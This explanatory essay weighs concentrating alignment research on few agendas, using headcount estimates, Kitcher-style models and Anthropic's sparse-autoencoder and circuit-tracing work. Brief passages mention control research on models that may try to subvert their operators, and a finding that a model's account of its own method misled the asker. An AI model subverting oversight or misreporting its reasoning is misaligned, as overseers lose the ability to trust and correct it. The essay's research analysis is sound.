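# The case for concentrating alignment research on a few agendas

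## What does it mean to concentrate alignment effort on a few agendas?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers at AI companies, universities, government institutes and small non-profits disagree about how to do it. Some think progress would be faster if more researchers worked together on a few approaches, with common tools and large teams. Others answer that nobody yet knows which approach is right, so a field that settles early may settle on a wrong one.

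An agenda is a research programme with its own problem, methods and account of how success would make AI safer. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and its most ambitious branch, reverse engineering, is one such agenda. A company can test a model on thousands of prompts and still not know what the model will do on the next one. So researchers try to break the network into interacting parts, work out what each part computes, and check the answer by intervening on that part. If they succeed, they could predict how a model will act in situations that nobody tested.

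Research on weak-to-strong generalization addresses a different worry, that people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers cannot study that situation directly yet, so they use a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal concerning future ones. They have a weaker model supervise a stronger one and look for the point at which the supervision fails. Most of the industry practises iterative alignment, in which developers adjust a model using feedback on its outputs, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

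A paradigm is broader than an agenda. As the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word, it means the concepts, methods and standards that a research community takes for granted. A field that does not yet have one is preparadigmatic. Gavin, the lead voice of a 2023 survey of alignment agendas (he gives only his first name), recalls being warned, when he entered the field, that it was preparadigmatic. He concluded that the warning was right because the active agendas changed completely over the next five years.

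Concentration means that a large share of a field's people, money or compute goes to a small number of agendas. How concentrated a field looks depends on which of these is measured. Gavin estimated that OpenAI's Superalignment project, which aimed to align an automated alignment researcher, had perhaps 30 people but about $100 million of compute, a fifth of what the company had secured. The project was therefore modest in headcount but enormous in compute.

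### How the field spreads its people

The most detailed recent map is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in the annual series that began with the 2023 survey. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts the work into about 70 agendas, according to its *Methodology* page. It covers all of technical AI safety, which is broader than alignment. For example, it includes control, where researchers design protocols for getting useful work out of a model even if it is trying to subvert its operators.

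For many agendas the reviewers also estimated the number of full-time researchers, or the equivalent in part-timers. A selection, from the largest to one of the smallest:

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Full-time staff (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by feedback on their outputs | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a network | 100–200 |
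| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a deployed model | 100 or more |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into interpretable "features" | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply light interpretability tools to concrete safety problems | 30–60 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
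| Weak-to-strong generalization | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
| Hyperstition studies | Study how stories about AI in training data shape AI behaviour | 1–10 |

Pragmatic interpretability is somewhere in the middle, with 30 to 60 people listed in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. Its researchers use linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property) and steering vectors (directions added to or subtracted from that activity to change behaviour). They judge these tools by results on proxy tasks and do not aim to explain the network completely.

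Whether the field is concentrated depends a good deal on how one treats iterative alignment, the top row. The reviewers put it at more than 500 people "in some sense", at least two and a half times their upper figure for reverse engineering. But much of that work is what any company has to do before it can sell a chatbot, and Gavin remarked in 2023 that it was not really an agenda. Without it, no single agenda is much larger than the others, although interpretability stands out as a family. Six of its agendas (reverse engineering, sparse coding, pragmatic interpretability, model diffing, lie detection and the extraction of latent knowledge) total between 220 and 480 people.

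That sum is certainly too high, because the same person can appear under several headings. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, appears under three of those six. Published work is another rough measure. Arb Research listed 44 outputs for the year under sparse coding, more than under any other heading except red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), and three under pragmatic interpretability.

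All these figures are rough. The reviewers worked from public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and say they are specialists in almost none of it. For control, chain-of-thought monitoring and weak-to-strong generalization, the top of the range is ten times the bottom. In the comments on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, someone from AE Studio, a company whose work has its own entry, complained that the three titles under that entry were made up, probably by a language model, although the links were correct. That error was in titles, not headcounts, but it suggests that entries were not checked closely.

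The number 70 is no more reliable, because researchers categorise the work differently. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, groups RLHF, constitutional AI (training a model against written principles) and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what people want from what they do) under value learning. Arb Research's reviewers spread the same kinds of work over several headings. Counting organisations is also difficult. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) thought it left out dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. The estimates can support the claim that reverse engineering has many more people than hyperstition studies, but not that control has fewer people than pragmatic interpretability.

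In 2022, a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), then a young organisation, described a field in which only a small range of agendas, largely RLHF and interpretability, were pursued at scale. The rest were a long tail of very diverse agendas, each with one person or a team of two or three working on it. The board member granted that the big organisations gained something from focus, but thought that many good ideas in the tail were being wasted for lack of institutional support. The 2023 survey shows a similar distribution. Gavin guessed that 80 people worked on ambitious mechanistic interpretability, and one or two on each of a string of theoretical agendas.

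By 2025 the tail looks thicker, with many entries at 10 to 50 people. Some of this growth is real. In 2023 Redwood Research was the only organisation working on control, with perhaps ten people, and two years later the reviewers also named Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of the change probably comes from how the reviewers group agendas. They now sort more by type of solution and less by the charisma of a founder, so a project that once had its own entry may now be listed under a larger heading.

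### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls for concentration could mean that the field as a whole should pursue fewer agendas than it does. They could also mean that the next researcher or dollar should go to an existing agenda rather than a new one, or that researchers should form larger and better coordinated teams, whatever they work on. People often make these claims together, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for all three, but a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

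A mentor can advise every student to join an existing agenda and still want the field to have many agendas. Suppose 1,000 people now work on 70 agendas, an average of about 14 each, and every newcomer joins one of those agendas. At Arb Research's estimate of around 20% growth a year, the field would have about 2,070 people after four years, or about 30 per agenda, without any agenda closing. Whether the field becomes more concentrated depends on which agendas the newcomers join. If they spread out in proportion to current numbers, every agenda keeps its share of the field. If the first year's 200 newcomers instead all join one agenda that began with 200 people, its share rises from a fifth to a third.

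The opposite combination is also consistent. Someone might think that 70 agendas are far too many, and also that the best one has only two people or does not exist yet. They would want the field to drop many of its current agendas, but would advise the next talented researcher to start a new one. Doubts about the largest agendas also favour sending new researchers elsewhere. In 2023, Gavin suspected, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability already had enough people. This is a view about where the next recruit should go, and it leaves open how many agendas there should be.

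Many researchers can work on the same agenda without being coordinated. Iterative alignment, the largest agenda in the table, has hundreds of people working on it, but nobody coordinates them. The *Methodology* page calls it "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", in contrast to Anthropic's work on circuits, which it calls very coherent. A larger, better coordinated team can also be set up to sustain many agendas. In 2022, FAR planned to build one technical team of research engineers and junior scientists and lend it to a broad range of agendas. Each agenda would have an outside research lead who could set and own its direction, and FAR would invest more in whatever worked.

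The claims also differ in who could act on them. A student or a funder can act on advice about where to add effort or money, and the head of a laboratory can merge two teams. Nobody can cut the number of agendas across the field, and it is not obvious that anyone could do so even inside one company. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he can very rarely get anybody to work on anything: "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

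Sometimes researchers converge with no one directing them. In a passage reprinted by Arb Research, the theorist Abram Demski says that his research partnerships slowly drifted apart over a decade because of differences of taste, and that one spring he and his usual colleagues found their separate explorations had led them to the same area. Such convergence is some evidence that the shared direction is a good one, but it is much weaker evidence when a funder has paid for it, because the researchers had another reason to agree.

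### The case and the main objection

The case for concentration has four parts. No single author sets out all four, and the writers it draws on were often arguing about something narrower. The first part is engineering scale, because some experiments need too many engineers and too much compute for a team of three to run. The second is shared tools and standards, which save each group from building its own and let it check other groups' findings. The third is expertise, the idea being that people who stay with the same problem learn from one another's failures. Gavin made a related point in 2023, complaining that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning no common knowledge of what others were doing or had abandoned and why. The fourth is coordination, since a team that divides up a problem deliberately should leave fewer gaps and duplicate less work. These arguments favour fewer agendas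 only when people are scarce. If a useful team takes 40 people, a field of 1,000 can staff only 25 teams, too few for 70 agendas, but if a useful team takes five, the field can staff all 70.

The main objection is that alignment researchers don't know which agendas deserve the people. Early consolidation could then produce lock-in, where a field keeps to an approach because leaving it is difficult, whatever the approach's merits. It could also produce correlated failure, where several agendas fail together because they rest on the same false assumption. For example, Arb Research gives a long list of assumptions that must hold for iterative alignment to suffice, including that progress is generally smooth, that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that deception is hard for a model without practice. If one of the important assumptions were false, the work of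 more than 500 people could fail at once, along with any smaller agenda that had implicitly assumed the same thing. One researcher who had started from a different assumption would then be worth far more than one five-hundredth of that effort. This is a strong argument against having fewer agendas, but a very weak one against having larger teams. The field's history may also show the risk of consolidating early. If the live agendas changed completely in the five years before 2023, a field that had consolidated in 2018 would have done so around work that its own members later left.

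## When does one large effort beat several small ones?

Nobody knows which agenda is right, but how many the field should pursue also depends on how much each agenda gains from extra researchers. Spreading out loses little if ten people can do most of what a hundred could, but it wastes nearly everyone's work if ten people can do almost nothing.

### What an extra researcher adds

Returns diminish when each new researcher adds less than the last one did. Most people expect this of research, because the first researchers take the easiest problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who calls this view mainstream though not universal, argues more specifically that returns to a research area are roughly logarithmic. Each doubling then adds about the same amount, so growing from 10 people to 20 helps about as much as growing from 100 to 200. However, he was writing about whole research areas, and a single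 agenda may behave differently when it is small.

Returns increase when each new researcher adds more than the last. This often happens because a project needs some work done whatever its size. Suppose a project needs ten engineers to keep its software and computing running. A team of 12 then has two people left for research, while a team of 60 has 50, which is 25 times as many researchers on a team five times as large. If 120 people split into six such teams, half of them do upkeep, compared with a twelfth if they form one team.

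A minimum team size has a similar effect. If an experiment needs eight people with different skills, a team with seven of them may get no result until the eighth joins. Once a project has covered its fixed costs and filled its essential posts, returns start to diminish as it runs out of easy problems. Its chance of success therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

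### Kitcher's model of the division of labour

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members between rival methods. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building tinker-toy models. Everybody agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses it. "They are still working on the problem," Kitcher writes, because in his story they could have found the answer only by guesswork. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but as a result no one in the community used the method that would have worked.

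In the model, each method has a return function, which gives its chance of success when n people work on it. The function is zero when nobody works on the method, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling that represents the method's intrinsic prospects. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. The community's chance of success is then the sum of the two methods' chances, and the task is to find the split of people that maximizes this sum.

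He first considers diminishing returns, where a method with n people has a chance of success equal to P(1 − e^(−kn)). Here P is the ceiling and k measures how quickly the chance approaches it as people are added. With N people in total, the best number to put on the better method is (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂)/2k. For example, with 120 researchers, ceilings of 60% and 30%, and k = 0.05, the formula puts 67 people on the better method and 53 on the other, although the better one is twice as promising. At that value of k, a method's first 20 people achieve about 63% of its ceiling. The community's chance of success is 86% with this split, against 60% if everyone uses the better method. Everyone should use the better method only if the community has fewer than 14 people.

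Kitcher then considers an S-shaped curve, for methods that need a critical mass. The chance of success is now P(3x² − 2x³), where x is the number of people on the method as a share of its full complement. Half the full complement gives half the ceiling, but a tenth gives only 3% of it. Even with this curve, putting everyone on one method is best much less often than one might think. Suppose again that there are 120 researchers. If a method's full complement is 60 or fewer, the community can staff both methods fully and should do so. If it is between 60 and 120, the community should still divide, since the last few people on a nearly complete team add very little. Everyone should join the better method only when that method could absorb all 120 people or more.

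Kitcher thought that vanity might lead researchers to divide themselves in this way without anyone directing them. He supposed that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. A crowded method then becomes unattractive, because each person using it has only a small chance of winning. In the example with diminishing returns, people who cared only about the prize would settle into an 85/35 split between the two methods. The community's chance of finding the structure would then be 84%, only about two points below the best possible.

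When a method needs a critical mass, however, people can get stuck. Suppose all 120 people are using the better method, and that each method has a full complement of 30. Each person has a 0.5% chance of the prize. Someone who switched to the other method alone would have a chance of about 0.1%, so nobody switches. If five people switched together, each would have a 0.44% chance, which is still worse than staying, but if six did, each would have a 0.52% chance, which is better. Kitcher concluded that some "local autocracy", where laboratory heads can move their staff together, makes a community more flexible. So larger, better coordinated teams can help a field pursue more approaches.

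Michael Strevens developed the model in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule is the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that it leads scientists to divide themselves efficiently among research programmes. He also allowed for two programmes both succeeding. If their chances are s₁ and s₂, the community's chance is s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂, where the last term avoids counting a double success twice. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that he required success functions with decreasing marginal returns. His conclusions therefore do not extend to agendas that need a critical mass.

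In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) give a numerical version of his set-up, with 100 researchers and two programmes whose chances of success are n/(n + 10) and m/(m + 50) when n and m people work on them. The best split is 70 and 30, but it raises the chance of a discovery only to 92%, from 91% with everyone on the better programme, because either programme is bound to succeed if enough people join it. If each programme instead has only a 30% chance, independently of the other, of being capable of working at all, the same split gives 35%, against 27% for a single programme. Most of the benefit of spreading out therefore comes from doubt about whether a programme can work.

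A real community may also fail to reach the best split. Muldoon and Weisberg placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a grid 35 units across and gave them two equally promising projects, one of which needed more people. The scientists knew only what colleagues within a certain distance were doing. When that distance fell to 12 units, most of them chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. Rubin and Schneider started their simulated community at the best split and had newcomers favour programmes in which people like them received credit. The community soon moved away from that split. Strevens later examined ways the priority rule might fail in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), and Kevin Zollman's network model suggests that scientists can also share results too readily.

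The simulated scientists are very simple, so the particular distances mean little. But the lack of common knowledge that Gavin complained of makes alignment look a lot like the short-sighted community on the grid, where projects became crowded because scientists couldn't see how many others were working on them. Under those conditions, an agenda's popularity is poor evidence that it deserves more people, or even the people it has.

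### An invented example with 120 researchers

Kitcher's chemists know that at most one method can deliver the answer, whereas several alignment agendas could work, or none. To allow for this, suppose there are 120 researchers and each agenda is sound with probability 0.3, independently of the others. An agenda is sound if its basic assumptions are true. An unsound agenda fails however many people work on it, and a sound one with *n* people succeeds with probability g(*n*). If the researchers form *a* teams of *n* people, each on its own agenda, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.3g(*n*))ᵃ.

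Suppose first that returns diminish, with g = n/(n + 20). A sound agenda then has a 50% chance of succeeding with 20 people, 75% with 60, and 86% with all 120. Funding one agenda therefore gives a 0.3 × 0.86, or 26%, chance of success, which could never exceed 30% because that is the chance that the agenda is sound. Dividing the people evenly between two agendas gives 40%, and among six gives 62%. Spreading out is better here because adding 100 people to a team of 20 raises g only from 50% to 86%, and they do more good on five other agendas.

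Now suppose that an agenda needs a critical mass, with g = n⁴/(n⁴ + 60⁴). A sound agenda has about a 1% chance of success with 20 people, 50% with 60, and 94% with 120. If 120 people are divided evenly among agendas, the chance of at least one success is about 28% with either one or two agendas, but only 2% with six.

So far we have assumed that the agendas are sound or unsound independently of one another. At the opposite extreme, either all the agendas are sound, with probability 0.3, or none are, so adding agendas doesn't raise the chance that at least one is sound. A second agenda then protects only against bad luck or poor execution. In an intermediate case, the agendas can be sound only if a shared assumption holds, which has probability 0.5. If it holds, each agenda has a 0.6 chance of being sound, independently of the others, so each still has a 0.3 chance overall.

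| Returns | How the agendas are related | One agenda of 120 | Two of 60 | Six of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | Independent | 26% | 40% | 62% |
| Diminishing | One shared assumption | 26% | 35% | 44% |
| Diminishing | All sound or all unsound | 26% | 28% | 30% |
| Critical mass | Independent | 28% | 28% | 2% |
| Critical mass | One shared assumption | 28% | 26% | 2% |
| Critical mass | All sound or all unsound | 28% | 23% | 2% |

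The case for concentration thus needs a threshold or strongly correlated agendas. With correlation but no threshold, six agendas still do slightly better than one, by 30% to 26%, but a gap that small could easily disappear if each agenda had its own fixed costs. With both a threshold and complete correlation, one agenda clearly beats two.

Whether one agenda beats two depends on how high the threshold is relative to the whole workforce. In the example, a sound agenda reaches a 50% chance of success at 60 people, half of the 120 available, and one agenda does as well as two. If it reached 50% at 40 people, two independent agendas would give a 44% chance and one would give 30%. If it took 90 people, one would give 23% and two would give 10%. The dividing line is the same on Kitcher's S-shaped curve, where half the full complement gives half the ceiling. There, everyone should work together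 only if the full complement is at least as large as the community.

The argument for a single agenda therefore weakens as a field grows. With 240 researchers and the original threshold, three independent agendas of 80 people would have a 54% chance of producing at least one success, while a single agenda would still have a 30% chance. In a field of 1,000, an even spread over 70 agendas leaves each with about 14 people and gives a 7% chance that any of them succeeds. Ten agendas of 100 people would give 95%, and one agenda would give 30%. The 95% is far too high, since it assumes that the ten agendas are entirely independent. If they all stood or fell together, ten agendas would give 30%, the same as one, but 70 would give only 6%. So a threshold of this size is a strong reason to go from 70 agendas to ten, but no reason to go from ten to one.

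The example also suggests that counting agendas is a poor way to judge how well a field has spread its risk. Reverse engineering, sparse coding and the extraction of latent knowledge all assume that people can find meaningful structure in a model's internal activity. Chain-of-thought monitoring assumes instead that a model's written reasoning reveals what it will do. If researchers moved from one interpretability agenda to another, the list would look more varied, but the field would be less protected than if they had moved to one that could succeed even if interpretability failed. Nobody knows how strongly the agendas' failures are correlated, but someone deciding where to add people can at least ask which assumption would have to be false for two agendas to fail together.

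In the example, one success is enough, which may not be true of alignment. Developers may need reliable ways both to monitor a model and to train it. If so, putting everyone on one of them guarantees failure, however high the threshold. The agendas in the example are also all equally promising. If one were clearly better, it would deserve more people, as in Kitcher's model, but the others would often still deserve some.

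### What a deadline changes

Many people in the field expect very capable AI soon, a view known as "short timelines". In the memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Ryan Kidd (2023) of MATS, which trains alignment researchers, took short timelines as a reason to do more work in parallel, because existing teams might not have enough "serial time". He also wanted the field to pursue agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", and he thought organisations should stay small because their vision becomes diluted when they outgrow their capacity to manage research. The memo is a list of brief discussion points and mostly concerns a shortage of people able to lead new agendas.

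His argument from short timelines is strongest if progress depends on steps that must be done in order. A researcher can't test a theory before someone has thought of it, or repair it before a test has shown what is wrong. If an agenda needs six years of such steps, doubling the team will not finish it in three. But a different agenda may need fewer steps. Suppose each agenda has a one in ten chance of being short enough to finish before the deadline, and ten people get through the steps as fast as 120 would. One team of 120 then has a 10% chance of finishing, while twelve teams of ten, on independent agendas, have a 72% chance that at least one will. If the agendas were all short or all long together, the twelve teams would do no better than the single team, so this argument depends on the decorrelation that Kidd asks for.

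A deadline can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose that an agenda takes 300 person-years of labour, which can be divided freely among researchers. With ten years to go, 30 people can finish it, so a field of 120 can complete four agendas. With five years it can complete two, and with two and a half years only one. If each agenda has an independent 0.3 chance of being sound, the chance that at least one completed agenda is sound falls from 76% to 51% and then to 30%. A 30% chance is poor, but a field that kept four agendas going with two and a half years left would finish none of them. On this view, a shorter deadline raises the number of people each agenda needs, so the field has to pursue fewer agendas.

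The two arguments differ on whether progress is limited by steps that must follow one another or by the total amount of labour. A real agenda probably has both limits, and the slower one determines when it finishes. Suppose the agenda of 300 person-years also contains a sequence of steps that takes at least three years, however many people work on it. With 50 people, the labour takes six years, so adding people would help a great deal. With 100, the labour takes three years, and adding more people would not make the agenda finish any sooner. People who agree about the deadline can therefore give opposite advice and still be right about the agendas they have in mind.

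Theoretical work is the most likely to involve steps that nobody can speed up. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a question on the forum LessWrong, starts from alignment researcher Nate Soares's claim that some work, such as Einstein's on general relativity, needs years of uninterrupted thought by one person. The questioner assumes for the sake of discussion that the hardest parts of alignment are like this, and asks how researchers might work on them in parallel anyway. If the assumption is right, adding people to one theoretical agenda achieves little. This limit applies much less to work such as building test sets or running the same experiment on many models, which people can divide fairly easily.

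The balance between the two limits may also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes research as limited either by raw inputs, such as people and compute, or by the means of dividing up the work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. Its author thinks that a lack of inputs has usually been the greater obstacle, but that this could change if automation makes research inputs grow very quickly. Some technologies, such as teams of AI agents, let one project use more compute at once. Such teams would weaken the argument that only a large human team can finish alignment work in time, and strengthen Kidd's argument. But if the agents' experiments needed a lot of compute, a few well-funded agendas could still use up what the field has.

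A deadline also affects how much it is worth to find out which agenda is right. Kitcher treats a similar choice between two theories, one of which is true. The likelier theory is true with probability q₁ and the other with probability q₂. A community can put everyone on the likelier theory, or it can staff both and see which one overcomes its problems. Developing the true theory with everyone's help is worth u₁, and putting everyone on the false theory loses u₁. Merely settling which theory is true is worth a smaller amount, u₂. If the community can staff both theories properly, the true one overcomes its problems with probability p, and dividing is better when p·u₂ is greater than (q₁ − q₂)·u₁.

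At odds of 51 to 49, the right-hand side is only a fiftieth of u₁, and dividing is nearly always better. At 80 to 20, it is 0.6 of u₁. If p is 0.5, dividing can never be better at those odds, because u₂ is smaller than u₁. A short deadline reduces u₂ further, because learning which agenda was right is of little use when nobody has time to develop it. Time pressure is therefore a reason to concentrate, but only for a community that is already fairly confident in one agenda. Alignment agendas have turned over so quickly that researchers have little basis for odds of 80 to 20.

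Kitcher also assumes that success is recognisable, so that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true. Kidd notes that alignment has little "ground truth" compared with ordinary science, with mechanistic interpretability as a possible exception. An agenda could therefore have plenty of staff and good results on today's models by the deadline and still be unsound. A second team working from different assumptions might at least notice the flaw.

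## What does a large engineering team add to interpretability?

The case for fewer, larger agendas is strongest where a team below a certain size can do almost nothing. Nobody has measured that size for an alignment agenda. Interpretability offers some evidence, because Anthropic has described in detail what happened when its team moved from a toy model to a commercial one. Most of that work used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a model's internal activity into interpretable "features".

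### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. These numbers are the model's activations, and a single one rarely means anything by itself. Researchers suspect that a concept is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many of the numbers. They also suspect that a model uses many more directions than it has numbers, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. This is possible if the directions are nearly at right angles and only a few are active at once. If both ideas are right, the activations at any moment are roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and the problem is to work out the dictionary.

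Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They ran the model on a large amount of text and recorded its activations halfway through its layers. Then they trained a second network, with two layers of its own, to copy the recordings. Its first layer, the encoder, turns a recorded vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths fᵢ(x), and sets any negative strength to zero. Its second layer, the decoder, gives each feature a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the recording as

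x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector. If the network could use all its features at once, it could copy the activations easily, but researchers would learn nothing from the copy. Training therefore minimises the average, over all the recordings, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is a penalty for using features, which rises with their strength. Its weight is λ, which Templeton and colleagues set to 5. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise make it negligible by making every strength tiny and every direction very long.

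The trade-off is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose x contains a direction of length one with strength a, and no other feature overlaps with it. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 5, the network records a strength of 10 as 7.5 and a strength of 2 as zero. The penalty therefore keeps most features at zero, but it also understates the strength of the rest. Templeton and colleagues called this shrinkage and believed that it significantly harmed their results.

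Training an SAE produces features but doesn't identify what they represent. To find out, researchers read the passages on which a feature is most active, then fix it at an artificial value and see how the model's behaviour changes. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising it made the model produce an error message for correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

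### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's team published its first SAE results in October 2023, from a one-layer language model. A major concern at the time was that the method would not work on commercial-size models. By May 2024, the team had trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Features left (calculated) |
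|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live features. On average, fewer than 300 features are active on a token, and together they account for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

Three weeks later, Anthropic published *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), a recruiting post for engineers. It predicts that engineering will be "one of the major bottlenecks to progress" in interpretability. The team then had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. The post gives the number of features found in Sonnet as "tens of millions", which is true only if dead features are included. Anthropic had an obvious reason to stress engineering problems when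 hiring engineers, but the post describes two of them in enough detail for a reader to judge how hard they were.

One engineering problem was shuffling the data. An SAE can learn false patterns from the order of its training data, so the team has to put the recordings in random order. This is easy when the data fit on one machine, but by the time of the 2023 paper, the team had 100 billion recordings of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes, for the one-layer model alone. They had been splitting the shuffle into many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote out its share of the result. If each job had written 100 gigabytes, the shuffle would have taken 1,000 jobs, which together would have read 100,000 terabytes. The shuffle took hours at first and later took days.

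The replacement works in passes. Each job reads a different part of the data, shuffles it in memory, and divides it among 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, and so on. This turns one large shuffle into 100 smaller ones, and the team can repeat the procedure on any that are still too large. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, one pass can shuffle 100 gigabytes, two passes 10 terabytes, and three passes a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). The team's 100 terabytes would need three passes. The first splits the data into one-terabyte groups, the second splits those into 10-gigabyte groups, and the third shuffles each of these in memory. The jobs read 300 terabytes in all, about 300 times less than in the earlier example.

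The other problem was finding examples for millions of features. To interpret a feature, a researcher needs to see the passages that activate it most strongly, along with a random sample of weaker ones. The team searched 100 million tokens for these, and with up to 300 features active per token on average, they had as many as 30 billion activations to sort through. They split both the text and the features among many jobs, had each job keep its best examples, and then merged the results. They also wanted to show how each feature responded to the words around an example. Because the examples were scattered across the dataset, a job would have had to read a lot of data it did not need. So the team added another pass through the dataset, which saved the activations for each group of features in a separate file.

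A third problem, known only secondhand, was that the larger SAEs no longer fit on one GPU (the type of chip used to train neural networks), so the engineers had to split each SAE across several. This account comes from Strad, a recent graduate who wrote up a recorded discussion among the team.

These problems are an obstacle for a team of two or three, which could easily spend months on them. Yet Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that a large-scale shuffle is neither novel nor cutting-edge, and they adapted theirs from a method in a blog post. The work is a good example of how a large team avoids duplicated effort, since three teams of six would each have had to do what one team of 18 did once. It is much weaker evidence that a small team could not have done it.

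Anthropic also built the infrastructure in stages. The team did not know at first whether SAEs would work, so they ran small experiments and invested in software for larger ones after becoming more confident. They explain that many research ideas fail, so they do not invest heavily in infrastructure for an idea until it has had some success. Their earlier papers, including the one that demonstrated superposition in toy networks, had needed relatively little engineering. This supports enlarging an agenda after a small team has produced promising results. A field that followed the same policy would keep many small projects going and enlarge a few of them, rather than choosing those few in advance.

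The team had 18 members in June, and a field of 1,000 people could staff 55 teams of that size. If 18 people are enough for one of the most engineering-heavy projects in alignment, the threshold is well below the 60 people assumed in the previous section's example. However, the project needed more than that headcount suggests. The Sonnet paper has 26 authors, so at least eight of them were not on the team in June. The team also had a commercial model to study and a company to pay for the computing, both of which an independent group of 18 would have lacked.

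The algorithms were also a bottleneck, and engineering improvements such as a better shuffle would not be enough to overcome it. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Sonnet. They expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing than Anthropic had used to train Sonnet itself. They called this untenable and said the field must find significantly more efficient algorithms.

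The team also lacked a good way to measure success. The loss measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations with few features, but the researchers want features that people can understand and that explain the model's behaviour. Improving the first can fail to improve the second. When the team tried a different penalty for using features, their proxy measures improved but the features became less interpretable, and they did not know why. Larger runs lowered the loss quite predictably, roughly as a power law in compute. That made the project easy to scale, but it did not show whether the extra features were useful for safety, and later tests gave reasons to doubt that they were.

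### Circuit tracing

An SAE can show which features are active at one point in a model, but not how one feature leads to another. Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, published in 2025, addressed this by estimating how much each earlier feature contributes to each later one for a particular prompt. Researchers then draw the main contributions as an attribution graph, which leads from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

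*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article about later work, lists the main findings for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model: reasoning steps that the model never wrote down, planning of rhymes in poetry, and circuits that work across languages. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes another finding, that the model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. This finding is useful for alignment because it is a case where asking a model for its method would mislead the person asking.

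Circuit tracing requires a trained dictionary, so it involves much of the same expense as SAEs. Only Anthropic, or someone it gave access to, could apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. But small groups had already worked on the basic idea. Templeton and colleagues cite earlier studies of how SAE features form circuits, including one on a model trained to play Othello, and a paper by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda that found circuits using a method closely related to the SAE. Anthropic's clearest contribution was applying the idea to a commercial model. The earlier papers suggest that an outside group could have found some of the same behaviour in an open model, though probably a less capable one and with a smaller dictionary.

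### A global workspace in language models

Anthropic says on its team page that its early work mapped models' internal mechanisms, and that it now increasingly applies its methods to understanding how real models think. The clearest example is a paper from July 2026, which depends much less on heavy engineering.

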